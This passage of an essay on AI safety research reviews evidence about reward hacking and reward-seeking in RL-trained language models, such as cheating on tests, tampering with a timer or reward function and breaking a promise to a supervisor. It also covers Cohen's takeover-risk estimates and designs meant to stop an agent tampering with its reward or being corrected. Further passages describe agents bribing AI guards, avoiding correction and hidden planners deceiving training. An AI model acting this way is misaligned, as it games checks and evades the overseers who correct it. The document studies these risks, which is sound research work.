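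The main disagreement is therefore over an empirical question, whether training for high reward across varied tasks produces policies that pursue the reward signal itself. Turner has partly changed his view. He now says he hadn't appreciated that language models begin RL already knowing what reward is, so RL could reinforce thoughts about it from the start. He still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce a reward optimizer. Disproving this would require a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tries to influence the reward signal itself, without having been trained specifically to do so.

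### Cheating on tests

Language models often cheat on the tests that developers use to reward them, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner (2025), in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, argues that a model that cheats has found an unintended way to pass, which doesn't imply that it cares about the reward it gets for passing. For direct evidence he points to *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment that put Claude through a series of situations leading to one where it could rewrite its own reward function. It did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

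That is a low rate, and it fits Turner's prediction. But Turner draws the line between cheating and tampering in a different place from Cohen. A commenter brought up an AI that was supposed to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Another commenter classed the timer as an input to the reward function, "akin to a camera". In Cohen's thought experiment, the agent interferes with the camera. So some of what people call cheating on tests is already a small case of intervening in the provision of reward.

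Even frequent cheating is weak evidence of a model's motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. But a model that badly wants to finish the task, by whatever standard the tests apply, would behave in much the same way as one that seeks reward.

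### Thinking about the grader

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the written reasoning of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from part of the RL run behind o3, before any safety training. On tests of alignment, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. The model also reasoned more often about scoring and oversight in general, including on hard engineering problems. In one test the model's reasoning got no longer, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

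Ringer's conscious model, which never sees its reward, would be surprised that some models reason about reward. But a model can reason about reward without wanting it. Turner points out that a model that writes about getting a higher reward may just mean doing well, or may be repeating what it has read about AI.

Evidence from inside a model is harder to dismiss in this way. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of the grader. When researchers steered the model away from this representation, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. At least some of its success had depended on representing the grader, much as Cohen would expect.

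*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment that comes closer to Turner's choice between reward and task. Researchers asked models for a number and left a stray hint in the prompt that a different kind of number would earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint over the user's instruction more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. When the researchers relabeled the reward as a "cost" or "loss", the model stopped exploiting the hint, so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned and unwanted.

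The experiment's weakness is that the model only reads about a reward, so it might interpret the hint as the real instruction or the whole setup as a puzzle.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to get around this by changing the model's beliefs through training instead of telling it anything in the prompt. They trained one copy of a model on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

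grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader prefers the opposite

The documents have to show that the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's. If they mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might infer that users want the same thing and write in the style the grader prefers for the users' sake.

Across four checkpoints of the o3 run, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its preferences among those three changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

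The researchers then used documents about honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
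|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% is more informative than the 87%, which is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it read any documents. In the 9% case, the model believed that the leadership wanted the task done and the grader wanted honesty, and it usually left the task undone. This resembles the choice in Turner's definition, because the model gave up the task for what it thought would earn reward. The documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, which would explain why both figures for the early checkpoint fell well below where it started. But that can't easily explain why the gap grew so much.

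Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The average grader gap on a coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Training a model to cheat can evidently make it more responsive to the grader's preferences, even on matters as trivial as how to write a loop, though cheating itself may be weak evidence that a model pursues reward.

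As a check, the researchers trained models to please a particular party and then tried to identify which one. They succeeded when the party was the grader or the leadership. A model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, which they attribute to weak training. The changes over the o3 run are therefore more reliable than the absolute level at any one checkpoint.

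These results count against the stronger forms of Turner's and Ringer's view, since RL made a model more willing to do what it thought the grader rewarded, against the wishes of the people it was supposed to serve. But the model doesn't meet Turner's standard for a reward optimizer, because it did what it thought the grader would approve of and did not try to take control of the grade.

Cohen's argument also requires an agent that plans for reward over the long term. The late o3 checkpoint once wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation", and a model that cares only about that grade has little to gain from taking over the world. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thought the checkpoint must be short-sighted in this way, because a model with long-term plans wouldn't cheat so openly. One of the researchers replied that such a model might,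 if it expected no serious consequences from getting caught. He doubted that the checkpoint could pursue a long-term plan, but said that nobody could yet distinguish short-sighted models from long-term planners by testing them.

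## How likely the assumptions are to hold, and designs meant to break them

Even if the argument is valid, how worried anyone should be depends on how likely its six assumptions are to hold. Cohen tried to estimate the risk in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The Future Fund had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 15% and offered $500,000 for an analysis that raised its estimate to 35%, which presumably explains the figure in his title.

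### Adding up the ways to survive

Cohen lists the ways people might survive, gives each a probability, adds these up and counts the remaining probability as the chance of catastrophe. "Dangerous agents" here are long-term planners that satisfy all six assumptions and could take over the world.

| Way to survive | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
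| A smaller group stops everyone from deploying them, using weapons, spyware or weaker AI | 15% |
| A smaller group does so with a very advanced AI that breaks one of the assumptions | 13% |
| Almost nobody is ever careless with very advanced agents | 3% |
| Every agent that careless people run happens to break an assumption | 10% |
| **Total** | **61%** |

That leaves 39% for catastrophe, which Cohen means as a minimum. He calls the probabilities in the table "optimistically biased" and warns readers not to take them for his real estimates. Adding them also makes the risk look lower, because it assumes that no two of the possibilities listed would happen in the same future. If they were independent, the same figures would give a risk of about 52%.

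Cohen's 20% for governments is generous. He lists thirteen conditions, mostly that a particular government passes a suitable law, and gives each a probability between 50% and 90%. If they were independent, the chance of all thirteen holding would be about 0.1%. He raises this to 30% because he hopes that countries will act together, then cuts it by a third, to 20%, for failures of enforcement. His 28% for smaller groups is also generous, since they would have to watch or threaten every well-funded programmer in the world, and Cohen himself asks what their compliance teams would say about that.

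In the estimate, Cohen assumes that people develop human-level AI by 2070 but sets no limit on how long dangerous agents might take to appear after that.

### The odds for each assumption

Cohen considers the agents that careless people would run and asks how likely each assumption is to fail in at least a certain share of them. He doesn't give each assumption a single probability of failure, because it might fail in some agents and hold in others.

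| Assumption | Share of agents in which it fails | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses as well as people do | At least 5% | 10% |
| 2. It decides rationally what to learn | At least 40% / 80% / 90% | 40% / 10% / 5% |
| 3. It has no large bias for the distal model | At least 35% / 75% / 90% | 25% / 10% / 3% |
| 4. Testing the two models costs little | At least 30% / 70% / 90% | 30% / 10% / 3% |
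| 5. A takeover is possible | At least 10% | 15% |
| 6. The agent can beat weaker opponents | At least 1% | 5% |

He thinks assumption 2 is the one developers are most likely to break by accident, because many already train agents to stay close to human behavior. But he expects this kind of training to become much less useful once RL is better than people at most things. For assumption 3, he expects developers to build agents on ready-made models of the world, which would make the proximal model easy to represent. Assumption 4 would fail if an agent stopped learning about its reward, but few developers would give up that learning without a good reason. Breaking assumption 5 requires physical containment, which he calls "a bit of an ordeal".

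Only the 10% for all the assumptions together is used in the sum, and Cohen chose it by judgment rather than calculating it from the other estimates. It has to be low if agents break assumptions independently, because a single agent that breaks none is enough for catastrophe. If each of ten agents had an independent 90% chance of breaking an assumption, all ten would do so only about 35% of the time.

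But agents might not fail separately. Turner's objection, which Cohen discusses under assumption 1, applies to ordinary RL in general. If Turner is right, every agent trained that way might lack the motive to seize its reward. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of this should replace Cohen's 10% with at least 30%, which lowers the minimum risk from 39% to 19%. Even raising the 10% to 15% would lower the minimum to 34%, below the figure in the title. The estimate therefore depends on Cohen's reply to Turner, which has serious gaps.

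### What the commenters said

One commenter noted that Cohen had reversed the usual method of estimating risk by listing ways to survive instead of steps that lead to disaster. The usual method, which the commenter associated with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, multiplies the probabilities of those steps. The commenter argued that uncertainty about the probabilities lowers the estimated risk, while listing ways to survive raises it.

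Suppose a disaster requires two independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Multiplying the averages gives 25%. The four possible combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the median is only 9%. The mean is still 25%, though the commenter thought it would fall too. If survival required two such steps, the median probability of survival would fall in the same way, and the risk would rise. The commenter conceded that this doesn't affect Cohen's total, because he adds his probabilities instead of multiplying them.

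A simpler bias does affect Cohen's estimate. He counts every future outside his list of ways to survive as a catastrophe, so the estimate is too high if he overlooked any. A list of steps to disaster has the opposite problem, since it leaves out disasters nobody thought of. Cohen also left out some disasters, and says readers may need to add them to his 39%.

Another commenter found the figures for individual countries close to contradictory. Cohen had given a 50% chance that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber would either find that nowhere he wanted to live allowed such work, or retire before he could finish it. The commenter thought this implied that the EU was almost certain to pass a law within about ten years. Cohen replied that the figures were consistent and deliberately too high. This is a fair defence of the logic, but readers can't learn much about his real views from figures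 he inflated on purpose.

### Short horizons and sealed rooms

Cohen wants researchers to design agents that break at least one assumption. The simplest way is to make the agent myopic, which is meant to break assumption 4. An agent that counts only the next few rewards has little time to benefit from a test, so even a test that gives up little reward may not be worth running.

Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that he had a hard time imagining an agent taking over the world for the sake of the next hour's reward. But if a clock determines when the hour ends, the agent could gain by breaking the clock. Designers should therefore ask how long breaking the clock would take, which may be much less time than a takeover.

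A second design, meant to break assumption 5, seals a myopic agent in a room with its operator. In the usual thought experiment about an AI in a box, the AI instead talks to someone outside, whom it may persuade to help it. In this design, the agent can only display text, the operator rewards it for useful answers, and the agent tries to maximize only the rewards it receives before the door opens. Sensors end the session early if anything threatens the seal.

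The agent might flatter or manipulate the operator to get more reward. But it would gain nothing by persuading the operator to do something after the operator leaves, because it doesn't count reward after that point. It can still learn from all its earlier sessions, since how much an agent remembers doesn't depend on how far ahead it plans.

Both designs make the agent less useful. A myopic agent is poorly suited to long projects, and a sealed one can help the world only through what its operator understands and carries out. Both designs also require the agent to have the time horizon its designers intended. That is hard to check if nobody can yet tell short-sighted models from long-term planners, as one of the researchers who tested o3 said.

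### Assuming the worst

Cohen's pessimistic agent breaks assumption 2. It keeps a set of plausible models of the world and judges each plan by whichever model predicts the least reward. It then picks the plan with the best worst case. If every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it.

An ordinary agent might cover the camera because it would gain so much if the proximal model were right. A pessimistic agent gives no weight to that gain as long as some plausible model predicts that the plan will go badly. Killing everyone would be new, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent should have at least one model in which doing so leads to low reward.

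The mentor keeps the agent from becoming too cautious to act. As the agent watches the mentor act without disaster, its models all come to predict that such actions are safe, and Cohen says it will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor. Whether it can do much better depends on how pessimistic it is. An agent with too many pessimistic models only copies the mentor, but one with too few might still try the experiment.

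Cohen was still struggling to build a practical version when he gave the interview. He praised RAMBO, an algorithm by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes that trains two neural networks against each other. One is trained to find a policy that earns a lot of reward, and the other to find a model of the world that fits the data but in which that policy earns little. Cohen thought a much larger version could plausibly be superhuman and safe.

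### Removing the reason to tamper

Hutter had worked on a different solution before the 2022 paper. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) looked for agents that would have no reason to tamper with their reward, however capable they became. They distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent can change its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or it can feed that program false information, for example by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera.

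They illustrate the first kind with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. A user on the grid will correct the mistake if the agent goes to them, and the agent can also step on tiles that change what earns reward. An ordinary RL agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects everything.

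Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that judges the future by its current reward function, so it gains nothing if the function later becomes more generous. In their example, the agent is collecting rocks and a user wants to correct it to collect diamonds. One version of the agent foresees that the correction would change its behavior, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The other version plans as if its goal will never change, so it doesn't resist the correction and ends up collecting diamonds.

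Neither version solves the camera problem, where the reward function stays the same and only its input is false. They address this with the AI researcher Bill Hibbard's idea of calculating reward from what the agent believes about the world. An agent that puts a 1 in front of its camera gains nothing, because it knows what it has done and its belief about the number on the box doesn't change.

Cohen dismissed Everitt and colleagues' solution because he thought it required designers to write a perfect model of the world by hand. That seems too strong, since they allow the agent to learn its model. The harder requirement is a reward function that can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. If designers trained that function on human ratings, it could learn to detect whether the rater will see a good result instead, which would bring back the original ambiguity. So the design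 escapes the 2022 argument only if somebody can specify the goal directly, a problem Everitt and colleagues leave open.

They also consider agents that infer what people want from what people do, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Cohen thinks these agents face the same ambiguity as agents that learn from reward. Everitt and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, such an agent would want only to make its evidence more informative. But it never observes the true goal, so its designers have to specify how behavior reflects what people want. The usual assumption, that people act more or less rationally, doesn't cover evidence the agent has tampered with. Even an agent that only wants better evidence might interrogate people by force.

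Cohen is more hopeful about a related agent from Everitt's thesis, which learns its goal only from the rewards it estimates it would have seen under a fixed, safe policy. That policy never covers the camera, so the agent never finds out which model is right and tries to satisfy both. But once it starts doing useful work, it permanently loses chances to learn about its goal. Everitt and colleagues add that a similar agent may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

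### Using other AI systems as guards

Developers might keep the dangerous agent and have other AI systems watch it. Cohen's main objection is that the agent could bribe any guards that also plan for long-term reward, while guards no cleverer than people wouldn't make much difference. In recursive reward modeling, which OpenAI called its main direction at the time, people use AI systems to help them judge more advanced ones. Cohen thinks these extra layers wouldn't help, because a sufficiently advanced agent could bribe every system in the chain.

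Cohen has a similar worry about debate, in which two agents argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Either agent could try to persuade the judge to run a program that takes over the world and settles the debate in its favor. The opponent would object, but might be recommending a program of its own. Cohen would prefer a method with a 20% chance of being safe every time to one with an independent 80% chance of being safe in each debate. After eight debates, the chance that the second method was safe in all of them is only 17%.

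Tools that read an agent's plans could help more, depending on how people use them. Suppose designers never give a reward above 0.9. If the agent's model predicts a long run of 1s, the agent is planning to seize the reward signal, and the designers can destroy the machine. Cohen thinks this would be valuable because they could then fix the design and try again. But if they train the agent to avoid setting off this alarm, it could take control and give itself rewards just under the limit.

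### Imitating people

Guards that imitate people would have no interest in the bribe. An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and does that. Cohen would most like everyone to stick with imitation and ignore his other designs. He entered an essay defending such systems in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that it won one of two third prizes of $25,000, though the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

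The essay grew into Cohen and Hutter's paper *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), which appeared in *AI Magazine*. DeepMind lists this paper on its website, though it had wanted its name removed from the story about the 2022 paper.

In a manuscript version, Cohen and Hutter mainly argue that an advanced imitator of humans should imitate them well, and no human has ever gained total control over humanity. A system that did so and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. They then answer six arguments that something inside the imitator might take over anyway.

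Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings in another world were broadcasting its data. These beings would match human behavior until the predictor relied on them, then make a false prediction that helped them take over. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world out of all the worlds they could exploit, and that a hypothesis that picks our world from the same collection without involving the beings is simpler and fits the data equally well.

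Evan Hubinger and others described a more familiar danger, in which a network contains a hidden planner that imitates people during training so that training won't change it. Cohen and Hutter point out that the planner's only useful job during training is to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that some network designs complicate it.

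Their case is convincing for a system that only imitates people. But Cohen himself says that human-level AI could be dangerous because it could help people build something more advanced, and a good imitation of an AI researcher could do that. Imitation also limits what the system can achieve, so developers will be tempted to add something to it.

### Going a little beyond people

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, which adds a limited amount of optimization to imitation. The system imitates a person on a good day, for instance by choosing only among the best 10% of the things the person might do. Cohen thinks that if the imitation were perfect, the system could choose among only the best trillionth and be very useful, but still probably wouldn't take over the world.

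Real imitators are uncertain, though, so in a new situation a sensible one may give a one in a million chance to an action that no person would take. Choosing from the best 10% can make that action at most ten times as likely, or one in 100,000, while choosing from the best one in a trillion can make it certain. Choosing from the best tenth twelve times in a row also weakens the protection by a factor of a trillion.

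Cohen's remedy is an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take. When it is uncertain, a person has to demonstrate what to do. Giving demonstrations takes up people's time, especially in unfamiliar situations, where they would most like help.

Developers already train language models in a similar way. They first train them to imitate human text, then use RL to make them more useful, often with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. Cohen thinks a careful version of this could be safe, but he objects to calling it "alignment", because the RL gives a reason to seek power to a system that had none. He noticed that OpenAI had chosen the penalty strength that gave the best performance, and he expected the company to weaken the penalty as RL improved.

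All of these designs give up something a developer might want, so Cohen doesn't expect careless people to adopt them by choice. Cohen and Hutter ask regulators to restrict the spread of long-term planning agents and to treat imitation learners differently, so that burdensome rules for safer systems don't delay the rules that matter. That line is hard to draw for language models, because the same model begins as an imitator and then goes through RL. A regulator would have to decide how much RL, over how long a horizon and with how weak a penalty, turns an imitation learner into a long-term planning agent.
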